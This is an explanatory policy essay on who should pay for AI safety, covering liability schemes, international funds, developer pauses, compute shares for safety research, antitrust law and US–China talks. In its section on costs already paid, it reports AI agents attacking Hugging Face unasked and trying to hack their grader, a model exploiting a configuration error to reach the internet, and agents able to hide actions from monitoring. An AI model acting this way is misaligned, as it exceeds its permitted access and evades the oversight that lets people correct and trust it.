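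Tran thinks scholars can learn from the nuclear model but cannot simply apply it to AI. A nuclear reactor is a large, expensive plant with one operator, whereas an AI product may have several makers. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's openly released model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, channelling liability to the local company could bankrupt it and leave the patients without compensation. Channelling it to the American developer would make that developer liable for a product it never saw. For the most serious dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, the developer seems the better choice because it decides what the model can do and has more money.

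Governments would also have to define an AI incident. A reactor explosion is obvious, but harm from a biased or faulty model can build up for years before anyone notices. Nuclear law has a milder form of this problem. Radiation can take decades to make people ill, so many members of the Paris Convention now allow thirty years for injury claims, compared with the ten generally allowed for property claims.

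Two other differences seem more important. In 1957 the American government limited the nuclear industry's risk because companies would not build reactors without help. Frontier developers are already building as fast as they can, so a public guarantee would reward them for what they already do. The sums available under nuclear schemes are also far too small for an AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and the minimum layers of the Paris Convention would cover less than 2 per cent of that. No pool could compensate anyone after a disaster that killed most people.

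### Public money for private accidents

A cap on what developers owe can make them less careful. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $250 million. A developer liable for all the damage would buy the precaution, but one that pays only the first $1 billion, with the state covering the rest, would not, because the precaution would save it only $5 million on average. An insurer or government could correct this by making the precaution a condition of cover, but only if it understood the technology well enough to know which precautions to require.

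Tran raises the same worry about no-fault compensation, which pays victims without establishing who was to blame. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners ran such a scheme for people injured by vaccines. It reached people in war zones and in countries with weak courts, and manufacturers could supply vaccines quickly without fearing lawsuits in dozens of countries. Many legal scholars think a no-fault scheme would suit AI, because it is often hard to prove why a model acted as it did.

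Far fewer of them want the state to fund it. Vaccines protected everyone in an emergency, whereas companies mostly develop AI for profit. If taxpayers covered the damage, companies would keep the gains without bearing the losses. Tran sees a better case for public money where a government takes part in the risky activity, for example by deploying the system. The objection to public funding applies to paying for accidents and is weaker against a fund that pays for safety research.

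Private insurers have started to sell cover for smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot that invents facts. Tran also cites a November 2025 call by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. This requirement would be useful even if the cover were far too small for a catastrophe, because insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But it would work best in rich countries with strong insurance markets, so a victim in D might still depend on an international fund.

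Tran does not propose a particular institution, and thinks the rivalry between the United States and China would probably make one hard to establish. Tran expects that any workable system would combine liability without fault, a pooled fund and some sharing of risk between states.

### What an AI organisation might cost

In October 2024, Curl, a law student at Harvard, reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what a similar organisation for AI would cost. The budgets ranged from $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. The table also shows what A would pay at the UN's maximum rate of 22 per cent.

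| Function | Curl's estimate per year | A's share at 22 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5m–$50m | $1.1m–$11m |
| Coordinating policy | $50m–$500m | $11m–$110m |
| Enforcing standards | $50m–$500m | $11m–$110m |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100m–$1bn | $22m–$220m |
| Joint research | $1bn–$10bn | $220m–$2.2bn |
| Sharing benefits | $1bn–$10bn | $220m–$2.2bn |

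These figures are rough guides because they show what other organisations spend, not what making AI safe would cost. Jones's quick calculation of what lower risk is worth came to $500 billion a year for the United States alone, fifty times Curl's highest figure. Curl also argues that money is not the main obstacle for several of these functions. Powerful countries, for example, may prefer to set standards themselves and control chip exports with a few allies.

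The research estimate is the most out of date. Even in 2024, Curl thought that a public body could not match the computing power of private companies. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $10 billion in less than two months. Curl's narrower suggestion still makes sense. A programme that only studied risks could test and adapt existing models, which takes much less computing power than training new ones. Developers would have to grant access to those models, and the programme could not buy that access if they refused.

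The politics have also changed. The UN has set up its scientific panel on AI, so a body now exists for the cheapest function in the table. In 2025, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommended learning from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's climate science panel, the WTO and the WHO. It focused on their methods, such as inspections and scientific reviews, but the WTO's budget cuts and the American departure from the WHO also show that such bodies can lose funding.

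Curl's advice on funding looks stronger after these events. He wants compulsory dues to cover an AI organisation's core work, so that it could continue if every voluntary donor withdrew. Voluntary contributions made up more than three quarters of the WHO's budget when he wrote, and some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. An AI organisation would face greater pressure, since almost any finding about a frontier model could help either the United States or China at the other's expense. Yet the American arrears show that compulsory dues do not guarantee independence. A reserve large enough to cover a year without the biggest payer would help, but the UN had no such reserve at the start of 2026.

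Governments may still find voluntary contributions easier to agree on. The UN Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly on paying for AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries was about voluntary financing. If donors insist on choosing how an organisation spends their money, Curl would limit how much of a programme any one of them can fund and require a minimum number of donors. He would also let poorer members delay their dues. Members who refused to pay could lose access to the organisation's computing power, model evaluations or emergency help. Like a threat to cut off chips, that penalty might work on D but not on A.

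Fees could replace part of the governments' share. Curl calculates that if the law required about 45 AI companies to each undergo a $200,000 audit, the organisation would collect roughly $10 million a year. With only the five to ten frontier companies Belfield had in mind, it would collect $1 million to $2 million. But frontier developers could afford a much higher fee. Ten companies paying $5 million each would raise $50 million, the low end of Curl's range for enforcing standards. The law would have to fix the fee and assign the auditor, because a company choosing its own auditor would have reason to look for a lenient one.

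## What AI developers have accepted and on what conditions

Frontier developers have borne some safety costs that no fund or law required. They have promised to bear others, often only if their competitors do the same, and have asked governments to impose still others on the whole industry. Costs a company has already borne are the best evidence of its willingness, followed by promises, then by requests for laws that may never pass.

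### Costs already paid

OpenAI's clearest sacrifices followed its own failures. In July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and they also tried to hack the program grading them, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI then paused some of its training, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run had waited until 28 August.

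In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, cut them off from the internet and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

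Some of the benefit went to outsiders. While testing the company's new defences, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, and OpenAI disclosed it. Anyone who runs the updated tool is now safer at OpenAI's expense. But most of the work repaired OpenAI's own systems after they had endangered other people. Under Shue's rule that those who make a mess should clean it up, the company owed at least that much, so the pauses are little evidence of whether it would pay to address a danger that a competitor had created.

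Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems. In August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Security was also the reason for the training delay described in its October prospectus. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November is harder to explain as a repair, because he presented it partly as time to improve alignment before the next model existed.

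Both companies kept competing. Ten days after Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI's newest model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to the Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

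Some apparent sacrifices have other explanations. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead with its stock market listing while safety risks were mounting. But share prices were volatile that autumn and companies in other industries were putting off listings too, so OpenAI may have given up nothing by waiting.

### Promises that depend on others

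A conditional commitment is a promise to bear a cost only if named others bear it too. Suppose two developers each make $10 billion a year if both race and $9 billion if both slow down, and each values the extra safety of a joint slowdown at $3 billion. Slowing together is then worth $12 billion to each. If only one slows, it makes $5 billion, its rival makes $12 billion, and each gets half the safety benefit, so the outcome is worth $6.5 billion to the one that slows and $13.5 billion to the one that races. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather slow together than race each other. If each promises to slow on condition that the other does, and each can check that the other has, neither risks ending up with $6.5 billion.

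A developer that makes a conditional promise can offer a great deal and lose nothing if it expects the condition to fail. One sign that the developer is sincere is that it puts money or effort into getting the condition met.

Amodei's September plan contains both unconditional and conditional promises. Anthropic committed without conditions to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The rest of the plan depends on others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Mowshowitz likewise read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic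 would accept the evaluators but would pace its models only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's delay in November went somewhat further than that.

The plan's other steps depend on the evaluators, because somebody must be able to confirm that a rival has really slowed down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the evaluators will come from several organisations and see what the company's own risk assessors see. OpenAI has promised to match this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, have already carried out a similar pilot review at OpenAI. They found several weaknesses in its internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes when they reported in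 October. To be fully assured, rivals also need evaluators who can confirm that such weaknesses have been fixed.

Anthropic once made a pledge with fewer conditions, promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new condition makes commercial sense, but it means the pledge doesn't apply when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is probably strongest. Since Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the pledge may seldom apply.

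Other executives responded to the September essay within days. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but he and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies could do it safely on their own, Ghaffary reported. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which dismissed OpenAI's support as lip service, reported that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, agreed with Amodei on X. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, ETV Bharat reported. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also counts Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among supporters of managing the pace.

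These answers agree on less than the headlines suggested. Huang sells chips to most of the developers, so a slowdown would reduce his sales, but he loses nothing by promising that other companies will behave. Altman's confidence in the companies is in some tension with OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which leaves the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one laboratory. A company can hold both views if it wants to slow down voluntarily until a law is passed. But President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so a developer that waits for a democratic decision may keep racing for years.

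A deal also becomes less likely as developers set more conditions. Suppose five developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being willing to slow down. If each insists that all the others join, the chance of a deal is about 33 per cent. If they agree to go ahead with any four of the five, it rises to about 74 per cent. The remaining developer could then race ahead, so the four would need a large enough lead, or enough leverage over it, to make the risk acceptable.

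The condition that American developers mention most concerns China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would be worthwhile even without a deal, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal. It would set the first limit on risk at a level the United States could achieve alone, tighten it if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China sped up. The government's commitment would then depend on China's conduct, and no company would have to judge for itself whether China was keeping its side.

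### Whether the employees' letter shows solidarity

In July, more than 1,300 employees of fiercely competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, by the Institute for Progress's count. Their request concerned automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors. They asked for an option to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The institute found evidence that such automation is getting close, as the signatories believe, but thought the size of the danger and the value of pacing were harder to establish.

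Common interest can explain the letter. An engineer at Anthropic and an engineer at OpenAI both want to avoid a catastrophe, and neither wants their own employer to be overtaken, so a rule that applied to everyone would serve both. Signing required little sacrifice if their managers already agreed, and the signatories asked the government to act instead of promising to give up anything themselves. On Sangiovanni's account, they share a more immediate goal and a serious adversity, but they have not yet had to show that they would set their own interests aside or share each other's fate.

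The signatories still stood to lose something, since many employees of these companies own shares that could fall in value if development slowed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, gave up more when he resigned in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested. Kolers thinks one person can act in solidarity alone, and might count the resignation as solidarity if Coxon was taking the side of people the companies endanger. For Sangiovanni, it would depend on whom Coxon was acting with.

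Amodei came closest to the language of shared fate when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A company that did so would pay to fix a fault that had so far embarrassed only its rival. It might act out of solidarity, or out of prudence, since its own agents might soon do the same. A case in which only the rival was in trouble would be a better test of solidarity. For example, if OpenAI had to stop training for three months to repair its security, Anthropic could wait, or at least not use the time to take OpenAI's customers. Neither company has published a commitment to do this for the other.

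### Who pays inside a company

A developer that puts more chips into safety has fewer for customers or capability researchers, at least until it can buy more. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

Outsiders know little about how AI developers now divide their resources between safety and other work. During one week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company calls the estimate conservative and points out that some safety research needs people more than chips. Press reports differ on what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Business Today describes it as safety's share of the computing power behind AI-driven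 research, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all the research computing power. Only the 6 per cent figure is reliable enough to use, though it covers just one week.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called for a much larger share, at least a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic had $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, according to the Indian Express article *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If $6 billion of that had gone to research, 6 per cent would be $360 million and a third would be $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the paper's proposal covers whole budgets, including pay, and the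 draft prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. But including pay is unlikely to close the gap. If pay made up a fifth of the research budget and half of that pay went to safety, the total share would still be only about 15 per cent.

A large pledge can also shrink relative to a company's total computing power without anyone breaking it. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 per cent of today's stock is only 2.5 per cent of the stock three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research within a year, before the pledge could shrink that much. A pledged share of all future computing power would grow with the company's stock, and a regulator could check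 it every month.

The AI Futures Project proposes two such shares as legal minimums. Developers would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent and rise once regulators saw that it worked. A company could also meet it by giving computing power to safety non-profits.

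Publication is meant to solve an enforcement problem. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than an auditor which one it is pursuing. A company that has to publish its code and results gains little by disguising capability research as safety work, because it pays for the chips while its rivals get the findings free. But researchers may avoid experiments on the company's newest methods, since publishing them would give away secrets, and those experiments may matter most. The proposal therefore lets auditors approve exceptions case by case.

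At a company like Anthropic, the minimums would take computing mainly from capability research. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that research took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025. If 100 chips were divided that way and 6 per cent of the research chips were used for safety, about 4 chips would go to safety and 56 to other research.

| Use of 100 chips | Before | Under the minimums |
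|---|---|---|
| Customers and other uses | 40 | 70 |
| Safety research | 4 | 25 |
| Capability research | 56 | 5 |

Capability research would lose 51 chips, of which 21 would go to safety and 30 to customers. Customers would get faster or cheaper service immediately but would wait longer for better models. Shareholders might benefit from more sales now but lose some of the profits they expect from future models. To stop developers from using customers to get around the cut in capability research, the proposal would also forbid them to train on customers' data or to buy data that outside firms had generated with AI.

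### Customers or capability research

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines the choice between these two sources. In its model, a single developer starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. As in Gan's model of a race, full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to lower that chance without too much loss to customers.

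Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger in every later month is multiplied by e^(−S). If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5)).

At the starting share of 5 per cent, the bracket equals 1, and eight months of work halve all later danger. Raising the share to about 15 per cent shortens the time needed to six months. Tripling the chips speeds up learning by only about a third, because half of the learning needs no dedicated chips and the rest has diminishing returns.

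If the extra computing power for safety work comes from customers, their share falls from 45 to about 35 per cent. They lose more than a fifth of their computing power but only 11.5 per cent of the value of the service, because they give up the least useful tasks first. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the chance falls to 51 per cent, and customers lose no more value overall. What the developer learns early reduces the risk in every later month, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same approach cuts it to 14 per cent.

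Taking chips for safety work from capability research lets present customers keep their computing power and gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step. But it also delays the finished system, and customers cannot use the research chips until the system is finished. Gan finds that the better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers would have more than 63.5 per cent of all computing power once the system is finished, delay withholds a lot of computing power from them, so the chips for safety work should come from those now serving customers. Below that share, at least some should come from capability research.

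That threshold depends on how computing power is split at the start. When capability research already takes more than about 64 per cent, Gan finds that diverting computing power from it does less harm than diverting it from customers, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic may be in this position, because by his reading of its registration statement, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. He concludes from these figures that the company should slow capability research to free computing power for extra safety work. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent. The answer also depends on how quickly each further cut in service becomes more harmful to customers. The computing power should come from capability research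 if the harm rises quickly, and from customers if it rises slowly, even when they could use none of the freed chips.

The fall from 75 to 51 per cent follows from assumed figures and is not a forecast. The 75 per cent again comes from the AI Futures Project's example, as does the 40 per cent risk after a year's pause at the start, which Gan used to set the productivity of safety research. If safety research is less productive than that, the extra computing power will reduce the risk by less. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable system is finished. When Gan lets it continue afterwards, a fixed version of the customer-funded rule leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on any delay, and it contains no prices or profits, so it cannot show what shareholders would lose. Its most useful result for a regulator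 is probably that safety work done early protects more of the dangerous period, whoever pays for it.

### Cartels, antitrust law and small firms

Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly resemble a cartel, whose members limit competition to raise their profits. A joint slowdown could be profitable because each developer could spend less on training and keep selling its present models for longer without losing customers to better ones.

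The shares proposed by the AI Futures Project partly answer this objection. A cartel usually sells less to charge more, but a developer that must use 70 per cent of its computing power for customers would probably have to sell more and charge less. The Institute for Progress also wants any pacing to move chips and staff from the riskiest research into wider use of AI and into safety. But AI companies compete on quality as well as price, and customers would still lose the better models that competition would have brought. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the risk, which is a reason to leave the decision to a government rather than to companies that might profit from it.

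American law is mostly similar. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. It could reject the same defence from AI developers that privately agreed to delay their models. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

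Even a public offer to slow down if others do might raise antitrust concerns. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose managers had used a call with analysts to signal that they would stop a price war if their rival did. A promise about safety is different from one about prices, and regulators may treat it differently, but a cautious lawyer would notice the similarity.

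Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to private deals between developers, but it allows several alternatives. A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did. Competitors can jointly ask for legislation, even if it would reduce competition, so the employees' letter and similar appeals by their employers are well protected. The law also treats joint safety research more leniently than an agreement to withhold products. Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle if Congress or a regulator orders a slowdown, because each company is then obeying the law instead of making a pact with its rivals.

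Another worry is that safety rules will protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $5 million inspection would use up less than an hour of Anthropic's recent revenue, but a quarter of the annual revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Exempting small developers addresses this fairly well. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed law would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would be reviewed every year and eventually replaced with a measure of what models can do.

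Exemptions help less when a challenger is large enough to come under the rules. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for capability research, while a challenger has 20,000 and uses 90 per cent. The leader has 50,000 research chips to the challenger's 18,000, a ratio of less than three to one. If the law limits capability research to 5 per cent of each developer's chips, the leader has 5,000 to the challenger's 1,000. The ratio rises to five to one because the challenger can no longer make up for its smaller size by concentrating on research. A regulator could allow the challenger a larger research share until its models came close to the leader's. But a fast follower may also be dangerous, so it should still have to meet the same safety standards.

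### What governments could make compulsory

Developers increasingly ask for rules that would bind them and everyone else. Amodei said in June that safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and export controls because nothing stronger had seemed possible. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company supported several state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but that transparency is no longer enough. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

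Under Anthropic's proposed law, large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Most of these duties would cost Anthropic little, because it already publishes risk reports and has promised to admit evaluators. A rival that does neither would pay more to comply. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to ask for the law, though this doesn't make it a bad law.

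On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams make sure that the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a committee of each company's board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not limit how fast the companies compete. Gan notes that it also sets aside no computing power for safety and does not specify whether customers or capability research should give any up.

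Auditors who had to enforce minimum shares would need better records than the companies keep. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the company plans its computing power as one pool, not by task. Its 6 per cent estimate came from labels that staff applied as best they could. A law could require companies to label every large computing job as customer, safety or capability work, and let auditors check a random sample. Staff who reported false labels would need protection from dismissal.

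Rules must also avoid punishing companies for reporting problems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If every such report automatically triggered a month's pause, the next company to find a problem would have a strong reason not to report it. One of the Institute for Progress's tests for any policy is therefore that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. A regulator could meet that test by imposing a short pause for an incident that a company reports promptly and a much longer one for an incident it hides.

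State law may provide a way to charge developers for this oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News. The register would give the government a list of developers to charge. The Institute for Progress proposes giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year. Split equally among five developers, that would be $16.8 million each, which Anthropic took in about every two and a quarter hours in the third quarter of 2026. A limit of 5 per cent on capability research would cost a developer far more, so companies that readily pay for inspectors may still resist the rules those inspectors would enforce.

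## What states and their citizens have accepted

Governments could impose the costs that developers resist, but they have spent little on AI safety themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute lists annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. Its funding comes to about 95p a year for each person in Britain.

Press reports put the budget of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million a year, or three cents per American. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, about 24 Canadian cents per person a year. Jones's rough calculation for the United States came to $500 billion a year, 50,000 times the American centre's budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because his figure covers all spending on the risk, while the centre's budget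 excludes work by the armed forces and other agencies. A testing centre can also achieve a lot with little money if developers give it access to their models. But even if the comparison were off by a factor of 100, Jones's figure would still be 500 times the centre's budget.

Joint funds are smaller still. Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping advanced AI safe and under control. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists its backers, who include the Canadian institute, Amazon's cloud computing business and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Governments, companies and philanthropists can therefore pay into one fund without first agreeing on how much each owes, but any of them can stop paying.

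In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a Global Fund on AI, mainly to help poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. Its target is $3 billion, but nobody is obliged to pay. The Cali Fund, which the UN's biodiversity convention set up in 2025, shows how badly voluntary funding can go. It asks companies that profit from genetic data found in nature to contribute a small part of their profits or revenue. According to Devex's *Taiwan bets on NGOs to boost global clout*, its only contribution has come from a British start-up. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor who helped to design the fund, said she was angry that governments had left it to the goodwill of companies. The fund has no annual fundraising target against which to measure its shortfall.

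### What each government says about slowing down

The United States leads in AI, so it would have the most to lose from slower development. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". His government accepts the small burden of monitoring AI but refuses to slow its development.

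At the same summit, President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He had said in July that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not one country's "solo performance", as MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reported. Xi sounds more willing to cooperate than Trump did in his speech, but he did not offer to slow China's developers either. China is behind, so a joint pause could leave it in second place, and it has an obvious interest in rules that bind the leader.

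The European Union has accepted safety rules, but it has not agreed to fall behind in AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that global leadership was "still up for grabs". The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the companies paying these costs are American, so Europe has mainly shown that it will make others pay for safety and that its own customers will tolerate some delay.

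Mid-sized countries can do little alone about the pace of AI development. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, argued at Davos in January 2026 that such countries should act together, since shared investment in resilience costs less than building a separate fortress for each. He named AI among the fields in which Canada was working with other democracies. Pooling would save money on research and testing. If ten countries each spent as much as Britain, they could fund one laboratory with £660 million a year instead of ten that repeat each other's work. But £660 million is less than five days of Anthropic's revenue. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more influence over the pace through their companies, on which chipmaking depends, than a pooled budget would give them.

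Poorer countries have mostly asked for a share of AI rather than less of it. More than 140 states sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion. Unless it thinks the danger is serious, a government whose hospitals lack computers has little to gain from a slowdown that delays cheap diagnosis. It also has almost no frontier development to give up, so it can contribute to restraint mostly by waiting longer for AI's benefits.

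### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each time their governments announced something about AI. In May the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would draw up a safety protocol. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported that he said the talks were possible because "we are in the lead". If cooperation depends on that lead, it may end when China catches up, which is when an unrestrained race would probably be most dangerous.

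In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House announced as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

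A warning channel costs little money, but it requires each government to reveal some of its failures to a rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. If an American developer's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, an early warning could stop China from treating the break-in as an attack, but it would also reveal what the agents can do. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

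At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has put it in a written statement or explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the American government had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing was threatening countermeasures. The chip restrictions impose a much larger cost on China than any the two governments have agreed to share.

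The wider relationship between the United States and China was fairly calm as a fourth meeting approached in December. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied that the United States sought the "strangulation" of China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two countries' armed forces were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, a subject they have far more experience with than AI.

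### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile looked for partners elsewhere. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but not the United States. Under the agreement, the organisation is meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and said "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology.

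Xi's most concrete offer was 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If a hundred countries shared these equally, each would get ten places a year. The courses may be useful, but they share the benefits of AI and do not contribute to the cost of safety.

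Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as part of China's strategy to win over the Global South and set the world's rules with its support. It adds that China also has an attractive product to offer in Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index and costs much less to run than the leading American models.

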